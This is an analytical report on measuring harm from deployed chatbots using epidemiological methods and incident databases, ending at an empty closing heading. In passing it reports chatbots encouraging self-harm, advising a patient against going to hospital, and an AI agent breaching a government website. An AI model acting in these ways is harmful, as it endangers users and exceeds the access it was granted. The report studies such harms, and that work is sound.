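# Estimating the Total Harm Done by Deployed Language Models with Population Health Methods

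## What a total of harm consists of

Language models are AI systems that write text in reply to text. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, they have become mass consumer products, and people have blamed them for harms ranging from bad medical advice to encouragement of suicide. The total harm they have done is still unknown. Much of it may be mild and widespread, some of it is rare and severe, and most of it goes unrecorded. Epidemiologists, who study how often disease and injury occur in populations and why, have long worked with incomplete data of this kind, and several research groups now propose applying their methods to AI.

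OpenAI reports in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* that ChatGPT has more than 1 billion weekly users. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) report in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that volunteers fill mostly with news reports, contained 1,460 incidents as of 2026. That works out to about one and a half incidents per million users, but the ratio is close to meaningless because the entries span many years and many technologies besides chatbots, one entry can stand for a single death or for hundreds of cases, and injuries that no journalist heard about are probably missing. Estimating total harm from such numbers requires some vocabulary and one formula.

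### The terms

An *incident* is an event in which someone alleges that an AI system contributed to harm. A family's lawsuit over a suicide that followed months of chatbot conversations describes an incident, whether or not a court later agrees. Databases differ on near misses. The AI Incident Database counts them as incidents, while the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, uses the separate term *hazard* for events that could plausibly lead to an incident. Under the OECD's definition, a chatbot telling a safety tester to take a lethal dose of a medicine is a hazard, which becomes an incident if a user takes the dose.

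*Exposure* is the opportunity for a harm to occur. For dosing errors, it might be the number of conversations in which someone asks how much of a medicine to take. A count of all ChatGPT conversations would be far too broad. A *rate* is the number of harms divided by the amount of exposure, say 3 poisonings per million such dosing conversations.

*Incidence* counts new cases over a period, and *prevalence* counts all the cases that exist at a given time. If 1,000 people a year become dependent on a companion chatbot and each stays dependent for three years, the incidence is 1,000 a year and the prevalence settles at 3,000. The two are easy to confuse in company statistics. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This is a prevalence, and multiplying it by 52 does not give the number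 of people affected in a year, because the same person can be counted in many weeks.

*Ascertainment* is the process of discovering and recording a harm. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a public database. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise the AI system's part in it, record it, and pass the record on. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definitions. If half the cases that reached each filter passed it, 1 in 64 would reach the database. Nobody knows the real proportions, which surely differ between a chatbot reply that goes viral and a user's slow loss of confidence in their own judgement.

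*Realised harm* is harm that has already happened. *Expected harm* is the average harm across possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Suppose a chatbot has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of helping someone cause a disaster that kills 10,000 people. The expected harm is 10 deaths a year, but the realised harm is zero in almost every year, so a tally of past harm would leave out the risk.

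The *counterfactual* is what would have happened to the same people without the language model. A man who gets a wrong answer about chest pain from a chatbot might otherwise have found the same answer through a search engine, or he might have called a doctor. The harm attributable to the model is only the difference between the actual outcome and the counterfactual. *Gross harm* counts the injuries the systems caused, and *net harm* subtracts the injuries they prevented. If chatbot advice makes 300 people go to hospital too late and gets 500 others there in time who would otherwise have waited too long, the gross harm is 300 late arrivals and the net harm is minus 200. Mengesha and colleagues say that a full analysis needs the net figure, although their case study of self-harm counts only bad replies.

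### The accounting formula

These terms fit together in one sum:

**total harm = Σ (exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share caused by the model × severity)**

Σ means calculating the product for each type of harm and adding the results. The third factor is the share of cases that would not have occurred without the model, which epidemiologists call an attributable fraction. The fourth factor needs a common unit for different kinds of injury, and health economists use years of healthy life lost. The numbers below are invented.

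| Type of harm | Exposure | Cases per unit of exposure | Share caused by the model | Severity per case | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidable illness after bad advice on a minor ailment | 50 million conversations | 1 per 1,000 | 10% | 0.01 years | 50 years |
| Death after bad advice on an emergency | 1 million conversations | 1 per 10,000 | 2% | 25 years | 50 years |

The first row represents 5,000 caused illnesses and the second 2 caused deaths, and the two count as equal amounts of harm. A database built from news reports might well include both deaths and none of the illnesses, so its readers would miss half of the harm.

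The formula is easy to get wrong. The second factor covers every case that follows the exposure, whatever its cause, and the third removes the cases that would have happened anyway. An analyst who starts from cases already traced to the model must set the third factor to 1 to avoid making that correction twice. The types of harm must not overlap, because a death listed under both "self-harm" and "bad medical advice" would be counted twice. A rate is also an average over the people studied, so a figure from office workers who use a chatbot to draft emails will mislead when applied to fourteen-year-olds who confide in one. A careful analyst therefore estimates each type of harm separately for each group before adding up.

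### The denominator problem

The number of recorded incidents depends on exposure and on the rate of harm, but also on the proportion of harms that reach the record, which has nothing to do with how dangerous the system is. Take a chatbot with 10 million relevant conversations in a year, one harm per 100,000 conversations, and a 10% chance that any harm enters a database. The database gains 10 incidents. The next year it gains 20. At least four histories would produce that doubling:

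| What changed | Conversations | Harms per 100,000 | True harms | Proportion recorded | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 10 million | 1 | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Use doubled | 20 million | 1 | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Reporting doubled | 10 million | 1 | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Danger doubled | 10 million | 2 | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Use tripled, model became safer | 30 million | 0.67 | 200 | 10% | 20 |

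In one of these histories the true harm did not change, and in another it doubled even though the model improved by a third. Santoro (2026) named this difficulty in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*. The denominator is the amount of exposure, which we divide into the count of harms. Without it, we cannot tell whether a rising count comes from failing systems, better detection, better reporting or growth in use.

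Something like the last row of the table may have happened. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that US users had about 4 million conversations in 2024, and 12 million in 2025, in which they sought support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimated that the chatbot encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of bad conversations therefore grew 1.7-fold while exposure tripled, and the rate fell from 60% to about 33%. I trust the direction of these changes more than the levels. The share of bad replies comes from OpenAI's tests on conversations that the company called challenging, and the estimate applies it to all conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, with all companies' chatbots. The estimate also counts bad replies rather than injuries, and nobody knows how many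 of the 4 million conversations ended in injury.

Santoro gives self-driving cars as an example of a field that mostly avoids the problem, because regulators can count both crashes and miles driven and calculate a crash rate. In hiring, by contrast, an estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but the number of individual hiring decisions that AI shapes is unknown because employers don't have to disclose it and vendors don't report it.

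Medicine has better records than most fields and still lacks an agreed denominator. Santoro lists three candidates:

- the model inference, meaning every output that an AI system generates, including those no clinician ever looks at;
- the AI-assisted decision, in which the system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds to it;
- the patient encounter in which any AI system was active, however small its part.

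In one year, a hospital might have 10,000 patient encounters involving a language model, 30,000 AI-assisted decisions, 2 million model outputs and 60 adverse outcomes. The rate of adverse outcomes is then 6 per 1,000 encounters, 2 per 1,000 decisions, or 3 per 100,000 outputs. Encounters are the easiest to count from existing data, but counting them treats trivial and decisive uses alike. Most electronic health records do not mark AI-assisted decisions, though better logging could fix that. Linking a single output to a patient's outcome requires more documentation than hospital systems now support. Santoro also considers the choice of denominator a moral one, because each implies a different view of who is responsible.

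Any of the three rates, multiplied by its own exposure, gives the same 60 outcomes, so the choice between them does not affect this total. The choice matters when someone applies a rate from one setting to another. The imaginary hospital's software produces 200 outputs per encounter. At a hospital where it produces 20, the rate per output would predict a tenth of the harm for the same number of patients, even if the care were identical. For chatbots, the choice is between rates per user, per conversation and per message. A rate per conversation counts a two-line exchange and a thousand-message one equally, although some models' replies have tended to get worse as conversations lengthen.

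Even a perfectly accurate rate does not determine the third factor of the formula. Sixty adverse outcomes among AI-assisted patients do not show that AI caused any of them. Santoro points out that establishing causation would take a controlled comparison with unassisted care.

### Why epidemiologists think their methods fit

Epidemiologists are used to populations of unknown size, exposures they cannot observe directly, and patchy reporting. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI has become a determinant of health and needs to be studied at the level of populations. Most existing experiments give people one task with an AI system and measure the result soon afterwards, which the paper compares to studying diet through a single meal in a laboratory.

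Their central idea comes from research on air pollution, which separates the concentration of a pollutant in a city's air from the amount a given resident breathes in. *Personal exposure* to AI is direct and chosen, as when someone asks a chatbot about a rash. *Ambient exposure* reaches people whether or not they choose it, as when an insurer uses software to assess their claim or an algorithm selects the posts they read. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) describes a form of ambient exposure that directly involves language models, in which people come across AI-made health content in everyday information systems without seeking it. Public health agencies, which once vetted a small set of advisories, could not check millions of variants written for different audiences.

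Users are the right population to put into the formula for personal exposure, but for ambient exposure a company's count of its users leaves out many of the people at risk. Parikh and colleagues note that platform data cover only active users and so lack a population denominator, much like studying smoking with only the records of cigarette purchasers. Surveys can also cover people who don't use AI. In a representative survey of 1,163 US adults, 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose, and 73% of those without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with at least a bachelor's degree. But when Parikh and colleagues wrote in April 2026, no nationally representative survey had linked AI use to health outcomes.

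A chatbot also changes while researchers are studying it. Cigarettes stay much the same over a year, but a company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight. The self-harm estimate by Mengesha and colleagues assumes that the share of bad replies is 60% up to July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Under these assumptions, applying the spring rate to December's conversations would overstate the number of bad replies more than sevenfold. Chatbots also adapt to each user, so two people who spend an hour a day with the same one can have very different experiences.

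One person's use can also affect other people. Standard comparisons of exposed and unexposed groups assume that one person's exposure does not affect another's outcome, and epidemiologists call a breach of this assumption interference. Parikh and colleagues expect AI to breach it because algorithms use everyone's behaviour to shape shared feeds. Suppose that 10 in 1,000 people would suffer some harm in a world without chatbots, and that with chatbots the figure is 12 among users and 11 among non-users who read what users post. Comparing the two groups gives 1 extra case per 1,000 users, when chatbots actually cause 2, and leaves out the 1 extra case per 1,000 non-users.

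Epidemiology is appealing here in large part because it has study designs for exposures that vary over time and for effects that spread through networks. Parikh and colleagues sketch a study of chatbot use and depression. For one year, researchers would log the chatbot use of adolescents aged 13 to 17 with no earlier diagnosis and record who develops a depressive episode. They note that teenagers prone to depression may seek out chatbots, which would make the chatbots look harmful even if they had no effect. They also note that the effect of time with a chatbot depends on whether it replaces sleep, friends or television.

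In this report, "AI epidemiology" means the study of injuries in people, but the phrase has a second meaning in the literature. In *Toward AI epidemiology*, Tempest-Walters (2026) uses it for a way of monitoring AI systems that advise experts such as doctors or loan officers. A separate language model grades how well each piece of advice agrees with the evidence and the applicable policy. In a trial on 19 fictional rheumatology cases, the grades were largely consistent when the model scored the same advice twice. The method measures the quality of outputs, and linking it to what later happens to patients or borrowers is planned for future work. Tempest-Walters calls the method analogous to epidemiology rather than a form of it.

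### Where the analogy with disease breaks down

Parikh and colleagues concede that people benefit from chatbots but not from breathing soot, and they warn that comparing AI to pollution risks treating ordinary AI use as a sickness. The effect may even change direction with the amount of use, with benefits at moderate levels and harms at the extremes.

A single rate of harm per hour doesn't work if the effect of use depends on its intensity. Suppose that an hour a day with a chatbot eases loneliness and five hours a day deepen it. In one town, everybody uses it for an hour a day. In another, a fifth of the people use it for five hours and the rest never use it. Average exposure is the same, but loneliness falls in the first town and rises in the second. An analyst therefore has to group exposure by intensity of use, and a net estimate has to allow negative terms for the groups that benefit.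 A gross estimate may leave those terms out, but then it cannot show whether people would have been better off without the chatbot.

Parikh and colleagues also admit that ambient and personal exposure are hard to separate in practice. A person may choose to scroll through health posts, for example, while an algorithm selects which ones appear. Another difference is that independent researchers can use the reports that governments require on pollution and the side effects of medicines, whereas AI companies hold most of the data needed to study their own products.

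The comparison also fits deliberate misuse less well. Dividing harm by exposure works best when risk builds up passively through recorded use, but criminals do not record their use and have no reason to report failed attempts. When Mengesha and colleagues applied their method to cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they could not classify the trend in either.

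## What news-based incident databases record and miss

The two best-known counts of AI incidents, from the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), both draw mainly on news stories. People sort the stories for the AIID and language models sort them for AIM, which makes a large difference to the totals.

### How the databases are built

In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) recalls starting work on the AIID in late 2018, modelling it on the aviation industry's practice of archiving and analysing accidents to avoid repeating them. Volunteers submit news articles, court filings and social media posts as *reports*, and editors attach each report to a numbered *incident*. Ten articles about one crash should therefore produce one incident with ten reports.

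The editors of the AI Incident Database most recently published their rules in October 2026. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires a specific event, an identifiable AI system, harm or near harm, and at least one source that supports the account. The system must also have played a causal part, though it need not be the main cause. Editors judge this by asking whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. They do not rule on whether each allegation is true. A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, an event qualifies if a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a scammer who uses a cloned voice, but usually not if a robot detects its own fault and shuts down.

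AIM collects and classifies incidents automatically. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of legally protected rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. AIM gets its news from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 events a day concern AI. A small language model discards the ones that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The models then label each article separately, and the event takes the most common label, so an event with three articles becomes a hazard if two of them describe only a potential harm. The software then finds the ten most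 similar existing entries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. The OECD does not check the articles for accuracy.

A third catalogue is the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC). *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an index of similar public reports that uses different methods. Its name suggests a wider scope, which could include controversies in which no one was injured and automated systems that don't use AI.

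| 2026 | AIID | AIM |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |
| September | numbering at 1697 | about 17,629 incidents and hazards |
| November | numbering at 1783 or higher | about 18,935 incidents and hazards |

Mengesha and colleagues collected the spring figures. The later figures come from pages of the AI Incident Database (AIID), including its list of incidents involving *Chatbot developers*, and from the OECD's monitor. The highest incident number in the AIID can exceed its total number of incidents, because editors retire the numbers of duplicates they merge.

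Between mid-September and mid-November, AIM grew by about 160 entries a week. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the AIID added 148 incidents in May, June and July, or about 11 a week. Mengesha and colleagues think the two databases draw on largely overlapping sources, so most of this fourteenfold gap probably comes from how each is built. Hazards made up 37% of AIM's entries in the spring, so they explain only part of the gap.

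Neither total is a count of harms from language models. Atherton, who edits the AIID, groups the 148 new incidents by theme, and only 11 fall under chatbots and self-harm, violence or other interpersonal risks. Another 19 are failures in court filings, policy documents and journalism, many of them invented citations of the kind language models produce. Robotaxis, delivery robots and other machines account for 18. The largest group is the 27 incidents of scams and impersonation, whose victims often can't tell which tool the scammer used. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that more than a third of AIID incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer. An analyst who wants a total for language models must therefore read the entries, and still won't be able to assign many of them.

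### One harm and six filters

In July 2025 a Florida pastor reportedly went to hospital with a massive pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block the arteries of the lungs. According to the AI Incident Database, which lists the case as incident 1609, the pastor's lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT had attributed the worsening dizziness and pain to less serious causes, recommended staying at home, and discouraged going to hospital. To be recorded, the case had to pass all six filters that Mengesha and colleagues describe, and similar cases could have dropped out at any of them.

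- **Detection.** An embolism is hard to miss. Someone who sees a doctor three days late about a milder illness, and recovers, may never know that the delay did any harm.
- **Attribution.** The patient connected the delay to the chatbot's advice. A doctor treating an embolism has little reason to ask what the patient read beforehand.
- **Recording.** Some account of the conversation had to survive. Many users delete their chats, and a hospital's notes may mention only that the patient came in late.
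- **Disclosure.** The lawsuit made the allegation public. Most people who get bad advice do not sue, and they may not want strangers to know about their health.
- **Capture.** Somebody had to submit the story to the AIID. The entry now has three reports attached, and its number shows that the editors created it between May and July 2026, some ten months or more after the event.
- **Scope.** The event fitted the definition, with a particular person, a serious injury and a causal role for the chatbot. A vaguer complaint that ChatGPT gives poor medical advice would have failed.

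If each of the six filters passed half of the cases, 6,400 harms of this kind would produce 100 entries, and an analyst who knew this could multiply by 64 to recover the true number. But the real pass rates are unknown, and small differences between them compound. If every filter passes 90% of cases, 53% of the harms reach the database, but at 20% only 1 in 15,625 does. Two kinds of harm could therefore be equally common while one appears in the database 8,000 times as often as the other, which makes a single multiplier for the whole database useless.

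Trends are just as unreliable. If all six pass rates rise from 50% to 60%, perhaps because the public has learned to suspect chatbots and editors have assigned more reporters to the subject, the number of recorded incidents triples even if nothing has changed for users. Such changes may explain part of the recent growth. Booth reports that AIID incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. Atherton told Booth that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* also notes that incidents have received more media attention while falling as a share of all AI news.

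### Which harms get through

The harms most likely to be recorded are sudden, novel, obviously connected to AI, and suffered by an individual who speaks English and can attract attention. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an American chatbot that produces a shocking reply, which goes viral and forces a statement from the company. Cases of algorithmic bias that reach the courts have a moderate chance of being recorded, as do incidents that academic surveys uncover. As an example of a harm unlikely to be recorded, they imagine a credit-scoring model, in a country where few people speak English, that penalises residents of certain postcodes until the lender replaces it. No single applicant can afford to challenge it, and no journalist notices the pattern. They cite several sources for this bias towards acute, dramatic events, including Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), whose *From Incidents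 to Insights* examined 962 AIID incidents.

Many harms from language models look more like the credit-scoring case. In August 2026 an Australian broadcaster reported that AI software a doctor used to write up an appointment had falsely recorded that the patient used psychedelic mushrooms. The story, which became AIID incident 1695, had a named patient, an obvious falsehood and a clear source of the error. A wrong dose or a missing symptom in the same kind of note would be harder to spot, and a patient who never reads the file cannot complain about the error.

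The AIID's rules also deliberately exclude much mild harm. A wrong answer that nobody relies on is not an incident, and neither is ordinary inconvenience. An invented legal citation counts once a lawyer files it in court, but normally not if somebody catches it in a private draft. Studies that report a pattern without identifying particular events go into a separate category of *issues*. These rules are sensible for an archive of events, but they are a serious limitation for estimating total harm, because even perfect reporting would leave out many small injuries. Paeth and colleagues point out that a chatbot with millions of users can affect thousands of them even if its probability of error is small. They propose treating repeated failures of the same system as *variants* of a known incident, which helps with cataloguing but still requires someone to report each one.

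AIID's treatment of diffuse harms may have changed. In 2024 Paeth and colleagues, who include AIID editors, wrote that the database indexed harms to society as a whole. Their example was a report that YouTube's recommendations had pushed claims of election fraud towards the users most inclined to believe them. The 2026 guide is stricter about aggregate claims and calls for identifiable events or a bounded episode. Counts from different years may therefore follow slightly different definitions.

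Private harm usually becomes public through a lawsuit. The AIID's page on chatbot developers shows four incidents in which the chatbot's developer also operated it, and all four are based on legal complaints. In one, the parents of a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon sued in California, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced his suicidal thoughts. A family with the same experience but no access to an American court might not have appeared in an English-language database.

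Lawsuits also discourage companies from disclosing what they know, because a written record of harm can become evidence against the company that wrote it. McGregor had hoped that companies would contribute reports of their own incidents, but eight years later they mostly have not. Many firms keep what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without the legal risk of using the word "harm". Those records could be far better evidence than news stories, but outsiders rarely see them.

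Reporting laws do little to fill the gap. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents but gives no authority the task of combining or publishing them. California's law, and New York's from 2027, cover only a few leading developers and only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control. Neither law requires public disclosure. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required AI-specific incident reports.

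The database also reflects what its contributors and editors pay attention to. The AIID had received 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, and 123 named contributors had sent 84% of them. Most contributors submit stories they happen to come across, but occasionally an editor searches for incidents. Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election, searched the local press, and worked backwards through earlier stories. At least 15 of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton says that such clusters partly reflect what the editors researched, so Kosovo's high count is not good evidence that AI is unusually dangerous there. A similar search in most other countries would probably turn up incidents that nobody has recorded.

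### Why a count can also be too high

News-based databases can also count one event more than once. AIM collects articles about an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate entry. If a death makes the news in March, the family sues in June, the company settles the following January, and a newspaper publishes a feature on the anniversary, AIM could record four incidents, although its check against similar entries may catch some of the repeats. The date can also be wrong. An AIM entry about an OpenAI agent that breached an Australian government website is dated 10 November 2026, but the breach took place in June. The news in November was that the prime minister had announced a regulator.

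The AIID's human editors avoid most duplicates of this kind, but their rules allow a disinformation campaign and one video within it to have separate entries if both are worth finding separately. The editors link the two entries as related. A researcher who adds up entries will count the video twice.

*Composite reports*, which describe a pattern or many separate events as one incident, cause larger errors. An analyst who counts entries will get a total that is too low. AIID incident 1585, for instance, is a report that Discord's automated moderation wrongly banned more than 8,000 users, but it counts the same as a single fraudulent phone call. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, is also one incident, and Paeth and colleagues could not determine exactly when it started or ended. An analyst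 who instead counts the people in each report may get a total that is too high, because articles about patterns often contain large numbers that do not refer to injuries.

AIM has many composite entries. On 9 November 2026 it listed as an incident a survey finding that 19.1% of American workers replaced by AI were later asked to return. A day later it listed job cuts at Qantas, the Australian airline, on the grounds that AI had contributed to a violation of labour rights. The summary mentions 850 planned cuts and criticism from unions, but no breach of law. AIM applies its hazard category even more loosely, including a forecast of job losses in Germany over 15 years and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese components for data centres.

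AI involvement is sometimes doubtful. Two AIID entries from September 2026 concern police officers who used a network of licence-plate cameras to track their partners. Software read the plates, so the system arguably passes the causal test, but the officers caused the harm by misusing a search tool. Many AIID titles describe a video as "purportedly" AI-generated because nobody has proved that it is. Under the editors' guide, a detection tool's output may not be enough to establish that AI was used, and editors may remove an incident if the claim of AI involvement proves unfounded. Paeth and colleagues note that even with complete technical information, nobody can directly observe what would have happened without the system.

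The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts AIM's entries into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. This modest use of the data is appropriate because AIM directly measures news coverage.

### What happened when researchers counted self-harm cases

Mengesha and colleagues also searched both databases for the kind of bad reply that their self-harm estimate counts. They used a language model to search the AIID for matching entries and estimate a range for the number of harms each one described. They compared the model with human readers on two questions, and its judgements fell within the spread of the humans' judgements, though the check was too small to prove much.

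For 2024 the tool found two matching entries and two harms. For 2025 it found 12 matching entries and between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. The 12 entries were as follows:

| Kind of entry | Number | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Individual cases | 6 | One person's suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts |
| Safety tests | 3 | Testers who drew harmful replies from chatbots |
| Composite reports | 3 | A psychologists' association's warning about Character.AI; OpenAI's statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thinking; a review of harmful chatbot personas on several platforms |

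OpenAI's statement and the review of personas produced almost the entire total. Judging by the digits, the other ten entries together contributed about 14 to 25. OpenAI's number also seems misplaced. It covers users who showed signs of suicidal thinking, regardless of how the chatbot replied, so it belongs under exposure in the accounting formula. The three safety tests are questionable too, because they show what a chatbot would say but involve no user in distress.

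The same database therefore supports two very different stories about 2025. Individual cases rose from two to six. Assessed harms rose at least 5,000-fold.

In AIM the researchers found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed composite reports and duplicates, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Nearly all of the apparent growth disappeared, and the remaining numbers are too small to establish a trend. The other database had similar counts after cleaning, with two cases for 2024 and six for 2025, which is somewhat reassuring. But both databases rely on the same kind of news, so they could easily be missing the same cases.

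### When a count is a lower bound

Mengesha and colleagues argue that a database gives a hard lower bound on harm, because the true number cannot be smaller than the number already recorded. They add that under-reporting is so severe that even a database with some double counting is probably a reasonable lower bound for most harms. This is plausible for common and private harms, but it isn't guaranteed. Leaving aside false entries,

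**recorded count = true harms × proportion recorded × entries per recorded harm**

The count is a lower bound only if the last two factors multiply to 1 or less. AIM's 77 entries for 2025 described three cases, or about 26 entries per case. At that ratio, the raw count is a lower bound only if fewer than about 4% of cases are reported in the news. If journalists reported 10 of 100 true cases, AIM would contain about 260 entries, well over twice the true number of cases. The proportion reported may well be far below 4% for bad medical advice, but it is probably far above 4% for suicides that lead to a lawsuit against a famous company.

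The AIID's figure of 10,014 may be a lower bound on bad conversations, since the researchers' separate estimate for 2025 is in the millions. But it would be indefensible as a lower bound on injuries or deaths, because most of it comes from entries that report neither.

To get a trustworthy lower bound, an analyst has to fix the type of harm, the place and the period, then read the matching entries, merge those about the same event, and remove near misses, safety tests and forecasts. The analyst should count people rather than entries, and use a number from a composite report only if its source counted people who were harmed. By this standard, the AIID supports a lower bound of six alleged cases of self-harm in the US in 2025. A lower bound on harm that chatbots caused would require evidence about each case, such as the chat logs or a court's findings.

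Cleaning the data does not make an incident count suitable for comparing the safety of companies or countries. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers against such comparisons without a measure of exposure and an account of coverage bias, and add that a lack of records is not evidence of a lack of incidents. McGregor has elsewhere called the database "the world's standard measure of AI harms", which is hard to reconcile with that advice.

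A valid lower bound on harm may still be too low to be useful. The statistical model that Mengesha and colleagues use excludes values for true harm below the recorded number, but they say this usually has little effect on the result at current levels of reporting.

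## Testing the databases against complete records

Researchers cannot check a count of chatbot harms against a complete register, because none exists. They can, however, compare the self-driving car crashes in news-based databases with those that companies had to report in California. Since 2014, the state has required companies testing these cars to report collisions and miles driven. Until new rules took effect in April 2026, companies had ten days to tell the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) about any collision during testing that damaged property or injured someone. The department's public list, California DMV (2026), contains 915 reports up to January 2026.

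Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for the AIID in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. McGregor, who started the database, co-wrote the paper.

### Three corrections and six phases

The AIID contained 75 autonomous vehicle incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, with none in 57% of those 128 months. Abraham and colleagues propose making three corrections to such raw counts before using them to identify trends.

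- **Reporting delay.** News reports on a car incident appeared 170 days after it on average, so recent months always look too quiet. The researchers calculate from past delays what share of incidents usually surfaces within a given time, and scale recent counts up. If half of all incidents surface within three months, a count of 2 for a month that ended three months ago becomes 4.
- **Exposure.** They divide the count by the amount of use, which for cars is miles driven.
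- **Media attention.** They estimate how far counts rise and fall with Google searches for the topic, and remove that part. They skipped this step for cars, on the grounds that bursts of coverage are short and do not systematically bias reporting.

They then sort each month into one of six phases, much as health agencies did during the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments had to act on incomplete case counts. Each phase is supposed to guide the response, from passive monitoring of rare harms to urgent investigation of growing ones.

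| Phase | Meaning | Months in the car series |
|---|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, which does not prove there were none | 73 |
| Rare occurrence | Incidents are sporadic | 0 |
| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use of the system | 16 |
| Endemic and unmitigated | The rate has settled at a high level | 13 |
| Endemic and mitigated | Incidents continue, but they are fewer and milder | 26 |
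| Rare and mitigated | Safety measures keep incidents few and mild | 0 |

The sorting rule classifies each month by how its incident count compares with the average and whether the trend is upward. It works poorly with small numbers. The average month had 0.6 incidents, so a month with a single incident is above average, and the rule could never assign either of the "rare" phases. A small change in one threshold also moves 26 months between "mitigated" and "unmitigated".

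### What the comparison found

From January 2019 to February 2025, the AIID's monthly incident counts had little in common with the DMV's monthly collision counts. The AIID recorded between 0 and 4 incidents a month, while the DMV recorded between 0 and 22 collisions.

Correlation measures how closely two series rise and fall together, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. Negative values mean that one rises as the other falls. Here the correlation was 0.123, so either series explains about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Because news can arrive late, the researchers also shifted the AIID series by up to six months in each direction. The highest correlation, at a two-month shift, was 0.199, which is still not statistically significant.

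Counts this small would weaken the correlation even if the AIID were a fair sample of collisions. If collisions averaged 9 a month with a standard deviation of 5.5, and each had the same 7% chance of entering the database, the expected correlation would be only about 0.45. The real correlation is well below that, so chance probably does not explain all of the weakness.

The researchers also sorted both series into phases separately. The phases agreed in 15.3% of months, and two unrelated series with the same mix of phases would agree in 9.7%. A statistic called Cohen's kappa expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible:

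**kappa = (15.3 − 9.7) / (100 − 9.7) = 0.062**

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so the phases from the AIID contain almost no information about the phases from the collision reports. But the test was biased against the AIID. In 46 of the 85 months that the paper counts, the database had no incidents, which automatically meant "no evidenced occurrence". The researchers put none of the DMV's months in that phase, so the two series could not have agreed in those 46 months. In the other 39 they agreed 13 times, when chance would produce about 8, and the difference could easily be luck.

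These figures are also less exact than they look. The dates in the paper span 74 months rather than 85. The paper says every month had at least one collision, but the DMV's list has none for April 2020, November 2020 or December 2023.

To find turning points, the researchers used an algorithm that splits a series wherever its average level seems to shift. It found five in the collision reports and three in the AIID, but only February 2021 and November 2024 appeared in both. These two matches are weak evidence that the AIID follows the collisions. All the turning points fall a multiple of five months after January 2019, which suggests that the software tested only every fifth month. With only about 14 possible dates, two unrelated series with five and three turning points would share at least two roughly a quarter of the time.

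Collision reports can fall without a matching fall in AIID incidents. The robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and its collision reports fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the AIID, however, car incidents were slightly more frequent in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. The difference was not statistically significant, but Abraham and colleagues attribute it to a spike in media coverage, which is hard to reconcile with their decision not to apply the media correction to cars.

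Finally, the researchers divided AIID incidents by miles. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the database gained 39 incidents while companies reported 23.4 million miles, a rate of 1.67 per million. The monthly count was flat, and the rate fell by 0.023 per million miles each month. Over four years this would add up to a drop of 1.1 per million, which is large compared with the average of 1.67. But the p-value was 0.274, so if the true rate had never changed, chance would still produce a slope at least this steep about 27% of the time. The data therefore do not establish that the rate fell, although the researchers treat the fall as a sign that growing use, rather than growing risk, drives the counts.

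The finding that the count is flat is also uncertain. Over the full period from 2014, a straight-line fit shows no trend in incidents, but a model designed for counts shows a rise of about 44% every 37 months (p = 0.007).

### Gaps in the official record

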